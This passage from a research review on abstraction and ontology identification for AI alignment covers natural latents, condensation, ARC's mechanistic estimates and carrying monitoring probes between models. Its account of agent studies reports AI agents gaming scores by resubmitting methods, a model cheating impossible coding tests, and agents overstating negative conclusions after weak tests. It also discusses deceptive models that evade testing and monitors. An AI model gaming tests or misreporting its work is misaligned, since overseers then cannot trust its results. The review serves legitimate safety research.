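The first and third lines hold because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always equal Λ′, and the second holds because the parts are independent given Bob's variable. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so p is 0 or 1 for every v. Alice's variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's.

If Alice's variable also satisfies mediation, it is a natural latent, and any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers satisfies redundancy. Bob might use the raw observations X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since either trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

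For translation between people and AI systems, this means that a system that meets the theorem's assumptions can't lack a natural concept, however alien its other concepts are. The same applies to an agent that changes its theory of the world. If a diamond maximizer's concept of diamond were natural over some observations, and its new physics explained those observations equally well, the new physics would have to contain something that determined where the diamonds were. De Blanc's agent had to search for a connection between its old and new theories without knowing whether a good one existed.

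The theorem has three assumptions. Alice and Bob must give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. They must divide the observations in the same way. Bob's latent variables must account for all the dependence between the two parts.

### The approximate theorem and a biased coin

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for two kinds of error. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how much dependence between the parts Bob's variable leaves unexplained. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after someone has seen only one part. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then limits how uncertain Alice's variable can be for someone who knows Bob's:

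H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are split into two halves of 500, the halves are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The share of heads in each half has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is now the coin's chance of heads. This is at most about 0.022, so each half is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.02.

Whether this is accurate enough depends on how fine a distinction the concept makes. Suppose the coin comes from a factory that makes two kinds in equal numbers, and Alice's concept is the coin's kind. Bob predicts the tosses as well as Alice does and has some variable that fully explains the dependence between the halves.

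| Possible biases | Uncertainty after one half (bits) | Limit on uncertainty for someone who knows Bob's variable (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or 0.60 | less than 0.0001 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

In the first row, Bob's concepts almost certainly determine Alice's. In the last row, the limit is larger than the one bit there is to know, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore gives much stronger support for translating coarse concepts than fine ones, unless each part of the data contains enough evidence to settle the fine distinction.

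The limit can also be loose. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's bias may be anything from 0 to 1. The concept is whether most tosses in the first batch were heads. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so the theorem limits the uncertainty of someone who knows the bias to about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04. The limit also gets looser as the number of parts grows, so it is better to treat many tosses as two large batches than as thousands of separate observations.

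These errors are averages, which is a more serious weakness for ELK. Suppose a flawless theft happens on one day in 10,000 and the diamond is otherwise always in the vault. The uncertainty about whether the diamond is there is about 0.0015 bits, so an agent whose concepts ignored such thefts would still satisfy any error limit above that figure. A small average error is therefore no evidence that the translation works in the rare cases ELK is about.

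### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory, condensation, starts from the problem of arranging information so that it is easy to use. Each later question concerns only some of the information, and a good arrangement lets people answer it by reading as little as possible. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which covers how to encode information when one has to encode all of it.

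For example, suppose two records contain 10 bits each, and 4 of those bits are common to both. There are several ways to store them:

| Storage | Bits read for a question about the first record | About the second record | About both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One file for each record | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A shared file and two private ones | 10 | 10 | 16 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. Its shared file is also a natural latent, because anyone can work it out from either record and the records are independent given its contents. The same is true of any arrangement of two records that reaches the minimum for every question, since its files cannot contain repeated or irrelevant information. If two people each found such an arrangement, each could therefore work out the other's shared file from their own.

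In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski emphasizes that condensation sorts information so that small pieces answer typical questions, which he calls "local relevance". On this account, a concept is one of these pieces. Ordinary compression, by contrast, mixes all the information together.

Condensation differs from natural latents mainly in that it covers a whole system of concepts and can be used to compare imperfect ones. The reports of the two unreliable witnesses share about 0.32 bits of information, but any shared file that holds exactly that much makes some of the reading unnecessary for at least one question. The reports have no exact natural latent, but some ways of storing them waste less reading than others. With many variables, condensation can also use files that are relevant to only some groups of variables, as "carbon" is relevant to both diamonds and pencils.

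Eisenstat's central result, the objectivity theorem, is roughly, as *Elementary condensation* puts it, that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree about its concepts. *A summary of condensation* describes the common suspicion that this theorem addresses, which is that the division of a model into concepts is arbitrary and depends on the model's prior assumptions and how someone built it.

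The condition "well enough" is hard to meet. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions but doesn't directly reward it for storing information so that answering each question requires little of it. A network could therefore predict well and still be far from a good condensation. The theory is also young, and a 2026 series of posts, *Research directions in condensation*, is mainly about how it might develop.

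### The critique of 2023 and what has changed since

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's work before either of these theories reached its present form. They distinguished the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim, often confused with it, that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They complained that most of the definitions and proofs were informal, which made it hard to tell theorems from conjectures and intuitions. They wrote formal proofs for two of the theorems themselves.

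They also found that several important claims lacked theoretical support, which Wentworth largely accepted. He admitted that he had relied on intuitions from physics and claimed too much when he assumed that the information shared between distant parts of a system would usually amount to a short summary. Another gap was that the results covered which information an abstraction contains but not how a mind or a network encodes it.

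The 2025 theorem addresses the complaint about informality with explicit assumptions, a complete proof and error terms. It also applies to just two parts of any size, whereas in 2023 Wentworth told Chan and his co-authors that he was interested in the limit of large systems and didn't expect a satisfactory definition of redundancy for small ones.

The first of the two claims, that many systems learn similar abstractions, is still unproved. Chan and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty with a spinning gear. One system might track the gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. The theorem rules out the second system if it has to account for all the dependence between the gear's parts, since every part carries evidence of both speed and temperature. But a system with limited memory and a narrow purpose may leave much of that dependence unexplained,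 and then the theorem doesn't apply to it. Wentworth and Lorell offer the intuition that limited systems will tend to use natural latents anyway, because no smaller variable explains all the dependence.

Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, made a related criticism in her review of the 2023 critique. She argued that if the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory has to study the process of learning. The natural latents theorem and condensation describe what good models have in common, but they don't show that gradient descent on a finite amount of data produces such models.

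Charlie Steiner, another critic, speculated that there might be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful. The approximate theorem allows this, since rounding the coin's bias in slightly different ways gives slightly different variables with similar errors. People and an AI could then have concepts that nearly match but differ in the unusual cases where an exact match matters.

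### ARC's estimates from a network's structure

ARC uses a network's weights to try to predict its outputs better than random sampling does, and it calls such estimates "mechanistic". This approach avoids the question of which human concept matches which part of the network.

Suppose a researcher tests a network with n yes-or-no inputs on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible combinations, and it outputs 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average output of about 1, because it treats the untested inputs as similar to the tested ones. A mechanistic method that started with only a crude argument for an average of 0 would raise its estimate to just 100/2ⁿ, because it would update on the 100 tested inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest. To reach 1, it would need an explanation, based on the weights, of why the network always outputs 1. ARC wants this caution because a deceptive model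 could behave well on every input anyone tests.

Structure can also reveal risks that are too rare to sample. For example, a disaster might require three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Testing only for the disaster would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three failures could estimate each one separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the three probabilities.

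This plan depends on a conjecture called the no-coincidence principle. According to a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, the principle says that if a system behaves in a way that a simple probabilistic argument makes very unlikely, the behaviour must have a structural reason. ARC also expects that the reason won't be much longer than a description of the behaviour. Mathematics has many examples that seem to fit, but ARC acknowledges that counterexamples could block its approach.

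Eric Neyman, who works at ARC, has stated one version precisely for reversible circuits, which rearrange the possible strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. In a random circuit, about one in 2ⁿ of these, or about 2ⁿ inputs, should give an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence. Neyman conjectures that an efficient checking program exists that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with no such inputs, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

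ARC's goal for neural networks is the matching sampling principle. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its outputs. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimator G can do as well in about the same time, given an explanation π roughly as long as the network's list of weights θ. In a first version, the explanation could have cheated by simply containing the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions c about the network M:

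E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The left side is the mechanistic estimator's average squared error over these questions, and the right side is the average squared error from sampling the input x. The statement is not fully mathematical, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It still gives the researchers a standard that a particular method can fail to meet, and their earlier work on explanations lacked one.

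### Results for random networks

In 2025, ARC found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several simple random problems that involve no training. One is to estimate how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set.

The main result of 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, applies to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are basic networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and sets negative results to zero. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width of the network and ε is the allowed error. ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to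 n/ε², so it is faster once the network is wide enough.

ARC tested this on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. Its best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare outputs. Sampling N inputs is of little use for estimating probabilities far below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N.

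These are real gains on a problem with a clear standard of success, though in practice the algorithms often take longer than sampling because ARC hasn't optimized them for hardware. The compute they need also grows faster as networks get deeper. Most importantly, the result involves no learned concepts, because a random network has learned nothing. ARC compares the result to the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step, which remains to be done, is to update an explanation each time training changes the weights.

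That step is hard because training can make a few of the more complicated statistics very important, and an estimator would need information about which ones. In a random network, these statistics mostly have little effect, and the algorithm can ignore them. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final weights. But in the 2026 account, the ARC researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice for an estimator. The researcher writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

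ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from late 2022, predicted significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a particular behaviour happens for the reason a given explanation describes. Nearly four years later, ARC still has no precise mathematical statement of that check and no general way to find explanations in trained networks. ARC has made progress, but its clearest success was on a simpler problem that it set itself later.

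### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and came to doubt that its plan would work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he wrote that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than his own estimate. ARC nevertheless recommended his posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

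His greatest worry was about facts that a network picks up from data. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights could explain those events. Any explanation of the model therefore has to include some such facts without a deeper reason. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a basic fact, it will not reveal the deception that ARC wants to find.

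Matolcsi also doubted that a program looking for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model represents the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not what connects them. The program might use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

Another difficulty is that good explanations often refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But "the AI system is competent and its goal is to keep a diamond on camera" explains the picture equally well whether the system protects the diamond or fakes the video.

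In 2026, the researcher who had returned to ARC replied to each of these points in a comment. ARC now intends to explain everything about a network that follows from computation alone, and to take only facts about the data as given. It had previously been willing to accept the value of a queen in chess as a basic fact, but now thinks a good method should be able to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning. One explanation about as large as the network would answer all ordinary questions about the network, so nobody would need to decide in advance which behaviour to explain.

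ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to model, and it would prefer simple ones, such as "Barack" being followed by "Obama". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so this preference should exclude it. The researcher agreed with Matolcsi that one couldn't rely on explanations that refer to goals when one AI system builds another, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new system was aligned.

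These replies make the plan clearer, but they aren't evidence that it works. The researcher conceded that explaining everything makes the agenda look much more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to the agenda's earlier steps. A later critique, *ARC's research agenda*, objects that the problem of unexplainable facts returns as soon as a model deals with real data. It also argues that a detector of unusual reasons would miss a model that was deceptive throughout training, because that model would always act for its usual reasons. In its 2026 account, ARC says it has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, although it now sees the subject as a set of well-defined technical questions.

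### From the theorems to a trained network

To apply the natural latents theorem to a concept such as "diamond", researchers would first have to find two parts of the observations over which the concept is natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate must still work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. This can fail in the vault example, where one part might be the camera feed. If a thief can fake the feed perfectly, nobody can recover the diamond's presence from it. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the diamond's weight, which a thief might also fake.

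They would then have to show that the network's internal activity accounts for nearly all the dependence between those parts, which means measuring the mediation error in activity with thousands of dimensions. Experiments on trained models have mostly tested whether particular concepts are present, not whether they satisfy this condition.

Even a network that passed both tests might be impossible to interpret. The theorem guarantees that a function from the network's variables to the human concept exists, but it doesn't limit how complicated that function is. The conditions could hold even if the network's variable were just the raw pixels in X₁, and translating it would then mean recognizing a diamond in a picture from scratch. Chan and his co-authors noticed this gap about encoding in 2023. It matters for ELK because training can favor a simpler human simulator over a complicated translator.

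Cryptography gives a reason to think this gap can't always be closed. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could end up scrambled this way, even the best analysis of the finished network would fail. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. Work on natural latents has no comparable plan for finding the translation, and ARC has not yet carried out its plan on a fully trained network, even a small one.

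## Ways to make abstraction research pay off within two years

ARC's work on explanations has taken years longer than it hoped, and people who expect powerful AI soon will want to know whether abstraction research has to be this slow. By the earlier formula for comparing research under different deadlines, a redesign helps if it raises the chance of a usable result by an early deadline more than it reduces the result's benefit.

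A project meant to pay off within two years should meet four criteria:

- It produces a result that outsiders can check within about six months, which leaves time for three or four attempts.
- It has a named user, such as a developer's monitoring team, who can say what they would do with the result.
- If it fails, the failure shows which assumption was wrong.
- It remains relevant to cases in which people can't check the answer.

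The last criterion addresses the main objection to any such redesign, which is that researchers who need a result in six months may keep the part of a problem they can measure and drop the part that made it hard. Google DeepMind made a similar mistake when it pursued better autoencoder scores. The objection applies differently to each of the four designs below.

### Finding a concept again in the next model

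When a developer replaces a model, it has to adapt any monitor that checks the model's internal activity for harmful requests. Collecting new labels for every release is slow, and it is impossible for questions people can't answer. Researchers could therefore try to find the old model's concept of a harmful request in the new model without new labels, and use labels only to grade the result. This is a small, practical version of de Blanc's problem of carrying a goal from one ontology to another.

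*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests the simplest method, which is to reuse the old probe unchanged. Tsatsos trained linear probes to recognize harmful requests in four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applied each probe to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. In the main test set, harmful and harmless requests used the same alarming words, as in killing a person and killing a Python process. The probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction separating the two kinds of request had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

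These successors were made by training the base model further. A model trained from scratch is a harder case, because its internal activity may be arranged quite differently. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, moved probes between unrelated models. They ran the same unlabelled texts through a Qwen model and a Mistral model, fitted a linear map between the two sets of activity, and used the map to apply Qwen's probes to Mistral. They used Mistral's labels only for grading. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an untrained network.

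| Concept | AUROC in Qwen | Moved to Mistral | Moved to an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's rules) | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Most of the concept probes still worked after they were moved, but the probe for jailbreaking lost most of its usefulness. Lee and Kondor also used the moved probes to choose the best of eight replies from Mistral, which reduced the share of harmful requests that received a substantive answer from 74% to 58%.

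They also give a partial reason to expect simple maps. If two models produce identical outputs and meet some standard conditions, the activity in one model's final layer must be a linear function of the other's, plus a constant. The natural latents theorem does not limit how complicated a translation can be. But a successor with identical outputs would be no improvement, and the version of the proof for models that nearly agree gives only an approximate map.

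A developer could turn these experiments into a routine test. Suppose there are 400 test cases for each model, and accuracy falls from 92.5% in the old model to 87.5% in the new one. The standard error of each figure is about √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.1 points, so a five-point drop is about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

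With 400 separate cases per model, a test would miss about a third of true five-point drops at the usual 5% threshold. Missing only a tenth would take about 750 cases per model. Using the same cases for both models also helps. If, on 400 shared cases, the moved probe fails on 28 that the old probe got right and gets right 8 that the old probe got wrong, the five-point drop is about 3.4 standard errors. A two-point drop would be less than one standard error with 400 separate cases per model, and the developer would need about 2,500 per model to detect it as reliably as the five-point drop.

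To interpret a drop, the developer needs two comparisons. One is a fresh probe trained with labels on the new model, which shows whether that model still separates the cases in a simple way. The other is a classifier whose only input is the words of the request.

| Result in the new model | Likely explanation | Decision it would support |
|---|---|---|
| The moved probe does about as well as before | The map still finds the concept in cases like these | Keep the monitor |
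| The moved probe drops, but a fresh probe does well | The new model still has the distinction, but the map missed it | Pay for new labels now and work on the map |
| Both probes drop | The new model no longer represents the distinction in a simple form | Rely on other safeguards and study what replaced the concept |
| The word classifier does as well as both probes | The probes may be reading the wording | Build harder test cases before relying on the monitor |

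If both probes perform worse, that is bad for the monitor but is the most interesting result for ontology identification, because it would be a measured case of a concept changing between models. The table also shows that a failure would be informative, and it is clear who would use the test. Tsatsos and Lee and Kondor have already shown that such experiments can be done with openly available models.

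The test should report accuracy at the threshold the monitor uses, because false alarms can increase even when AUROC barely changes. On a second set of requests, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This rose to 38–68% on the models that had learned to imitate reasoning, although AUROC changed little.

Those false alarms also support the objection. Tsatsos concluded that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. If 360 of the 400 cases are what they seem and 40 are deceptive, a probe that detects only appearances gets 90% right. Such a probe, a simpler version of the human simulator from ELK, could score 90% in every later model too, and the developer would conclude that the concept had survived even though the probe had never found it.

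Researchers can partly answer the objection by including many cases where appearance and truth differ, and scoring those separately. With 200 such cases out of 400, a probe that relied only on appearances would score 50%. Researchers could also choose concepts that people can't identify from the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses one such concept, whether all six of a model's answers to a question are wrong. The correct label differs from model to model, so a probe can't succeed only by recognizing a type of question that is hard for every model. The maps between models in that experiment are fitted on 12,800 neutral texts, mostly about other subjects, so fitting them doesn't require labelled examples of the concept.

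Lee and Kondor's method can warn, without labels, that a probe moved to another model shouldn't be trusted. It maps only the directions that at least one of a set of existing probes uses, and measures how much of a new concept lies within them. For privacy violations the figure was 1.4%, which would trigger the warning. But a map of the models' whole activity moved that probe to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the restricted map, so the warning was a false alarm about a probe that worked. Such false alarms may be acceptable where nobody has labels to check with, but the warning only indicates whether the existing probes cover a concept, not whether they track the truth.

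### Beating sampling on small trained networks

A perfect score on 400 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.75%, and the worst failures may be much rarer than that. ARC's attempt to outperform sampling is meant for these rare failures. Its clearest results are for networks with random weights, so an obvious next step is to try the approach on a small trained network.

A contest could test this within six months. Suppose the organizers train several small networks, each with 20 yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have about a million possible combinations, so the organizers can run them all and know exactly how often each output occurs. Contestants get the weights and only enough computing power to run a network on 10,000 combinations. If a network misbehaves on ten combinations, random sampling will miss all ten about 91% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for a better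 method to win.

Developers who want AI systems to correct other models' faults could use estimates of very rare risks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) proposes research on making these estimates for this reason. An automated researcher needs a score to optimize, and ordinary testing may never produce one for a failure that hardly ever happens.

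A loss to sampling would also be informative if the organizers varied one thing at a time, for example by using the same network at several stages of training. If a method worked on the earlier versions and failed on the later ones, the contestants would know roughly when training had created structure that the method couldn't handle.

This design's weakness is that someone has to define the output to be counted. A method could estimate very accurately how often the vault's camera will show a diamond without estimating how often the diamond is there. The method helps with events too rare to observe, but not with events that people would fail to recognize. ARC intended anomaly detection to cover unrecognized events, but has largely put that part of its plan aside.

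A contest scored only on accuracy would make it easy to ignore that part indefinitely. The organizers could add a second task, in which they train a network to produce the same output by two different mechanisms and ask contestants which mechanism produced the output for each input. If contestants did well at estimation but badly at this task, that would show that better estimates had not brought ARC's original goal closer.

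### Writing specifications for verified systems

Researchers working on guaranteed-safe AI most clearly need someone else to work on ontology identification. They want AI systems to produce code, controllers or plans together with a proof that these meet a formal safety specification. According to Arb Research, people could use this to get trustworthy outputs from systems they don't fully trust, or to build a gatekeeper that lets an AI system act only when there is a proof that the action is safe.

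These researchers need ontology identification because a proof covers only the symbols in a model of the world. It can show that a controller never lets a variable called "dose" exceed a limit, but not that the variable is the amount of medicine a patient receives. The approach can do without ELK because the proof doesn't depend on the AI system reporting honestly, but someone still has to establish that the variable matches the patient's actual dose.

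A general solution may be far off, but a team that wants to verify one system needs only a few concepts. For a drug pump, for example, the easiest variable to use is the amount the motor has pushed out. This differs from the dose the patient received if the tube leaks or a nurse attaches a bag with a higher concentration of the drug. In a six-month project, researchers could write a specification of the dose received, then pay nurses and engineers to spend 100 hours looking for situations where it gives the wrong answer. The researchers would then correct the specification and have new people repeat the search to see whether they find fewer errors.

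Each situation the searchers find would reveal something missing from the specification, such as the strength of the solution. Researchers could also apply the conditions for a natural latent. If the dose is a natural latent over two sets of measurements, such as the pump's log and the patient's blood tests, they should be able to work it out from either set alone. If one set isn't enough, a safety claim that relies only on that set is weak, however good the proof. Groups building verified systems, such as those ARIA funds, would use this work.

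This design is still relevant to plans that are too long for people to check. A verifier can examine a plan with a million steps, as long as the concepts in the specification keep their meaning throughout. But a powerful planner will search for any plan that satisfies the specification, including plans that exploit situations nobody thought of. People who look for faults by imagining ordinary accidents may miss these plans. Researchers should therefore also run a search program on a detailed simulation of the patient to look for plans that pass the specification but cause an overdose. The search wouldn't find faults that the simulation also leaves out.

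Researchers could easily do useful work on verification without addressing the ontology problem. Arb Research lists a benchmark for writing formally verified programs among the agenda's outputs, but many programs involve only concepts that are already mathematical. Whether a list is in alphabetical order, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's picture of the physical world. A project would count as relevant only if its specification included at least one concept, such as a dose or a patient, whose formal definition could fail to match what it refers to in the world.

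### Stating problems that AI researchers can work on

If automated researchers will soon be able to continue work that people have started, as Nesov argued, theorists could spend the next two years writing problems for them. How useful this would be depends on what AI systems can do with such problems. Two studies published in August 2026 got very different results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

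Chen and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, gave agents built on the model ten known alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and received a score for each attempt from three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

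Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Starting agents from a human idea instead of letting them choose their own made no clear difference. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

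In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage per question, and asked authors from the original papers to review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

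The agents' initial ideas resembled the original authors' own. Their main failing was giving up on these ideas after small, weak tests. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and one stopped exploring after five hours although it had planned to spend 42. AI reviewers found many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

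This study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found much the same faults, but they have not yet tested newer models. The two studies also set different standards, since a paper can fall well short of what a leading conference expects and still contain a better idea than a proposal someone wrote in a day. The contrast is still informative because the agents failed at judgement, which the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study largely did not require.

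Success on scored tasks may not carry over to work on abstraction. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method in about half an hour of training and learn from its score. The agents needed several benchmarks, because methods that improved only one did not generalize. A new definition of "concept" has no benchmark until someone decides which cases it should get right. The agents also relied heavily on existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one established approach. Ontology identification has no established approach that works, so imitation would be less useful.

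Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with ELK, which they describe as hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even tasks that seem to have clear standards often require judgement calls about what to test and how to interpret the results. They also cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. Nobody knows which open problems about abstraction are impossible as stated, so an agent working on them may often have an incentive to produce something that only looks like a solution.

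Theorists could reduce this risk by asking for proofs that a computer can check, and by accepting a counterexample as a full solution. Some problems are nearly in this form already. Neyman's conjecture about reversible circuits is precise enough to prove or refute, and someone could ask how far the error limit in the natural latents theorem can be tightened. Organizations that already run automated researchers would use these problems. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so theorists could also try their own problems without waiting for an AI company to take an interest.

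A trial could show within six months whether stating a question precisely helps AI agents make progress on it. Theorists would write the same question in a loose form and a precise form and give each to ten agents. Experts would then grade the answers without knowing which form each agent received. If one agent with the loose form and seven with the precise form made useful progress, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). At the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the agents would cost up to $60,000, and the experts' time might cost as much again. If precision didn't help, theorists would learn that vagueness was not the main obstacle and could put less effort into preparing work for AI systems.

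The objection is strong here because the hard part may be finding the right definition, and no proof can show that a definition is right. As a safeguard, researchers could publish about 20 test cases with each definition, including one in which a flawless fake image hides a theft, and withdraw any definition that misclassifies any of them. People would still have to choose the cases and judge the results. This design would therefore speed up the mathematics but leave most of the conceptual work to people, though they would find out sooner when a definition was wrong.

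### Grant terms that would help

Access to model internals is a bigger obstacle than money to testing concepts in successor models. Tsatsos, an independent researcher, and Lee both had rapid grants from the training organization BlueDot Impact, and Lee also had other support, but they worked with openly available models. Running the same test on the most capable models requires access to the internal activity of two successive versions, which only the developer can provide. A funder could ask for a written agreement on access before paying for anything larger than a pilot.

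Different grant terms would help with all four designs. None has been trialled in alignment, although the biomedical evidence described earlier gives some reason to favour longer grants. A funder could commit money for two years, ask for a checkable result every six months, and continue the grant whatever the result, as long as the researchers had run the test they promised. This would keep the quick feedback without the rule that drove people out of the slow agenda in the renewal example. The funder could stop early if several attempts failed for reasons that didn't depend on a shared assumption.

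Someone other than the researchers should choose the hardest test cases and keep them secret until the end. Chen and colleagues did this with their unseen benchmark, which the agents' computers could not reach. The grant should set aside money for these cases, because deceptive examples take longer to make than ordinary ones and would be cut first if the project ran late. The grant could also pay the named user to try the result and report whether it changed a decision. Otherwise a developer may agree to be named in an application and never look at the work again.

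Funders should not apply the four criteria to every grant in the field. Wentworth worked on natural abstractions for years before he and Lorell had a complete proof of their 2025 theorem, and for most of that time he could not have named a user or promised a checkable result in six months. The natural-latent test in the drug-pump example depends on definitions from that work. If funders supported only projects with a two-year payoff, those projects would eventually run out of new theory to apply.
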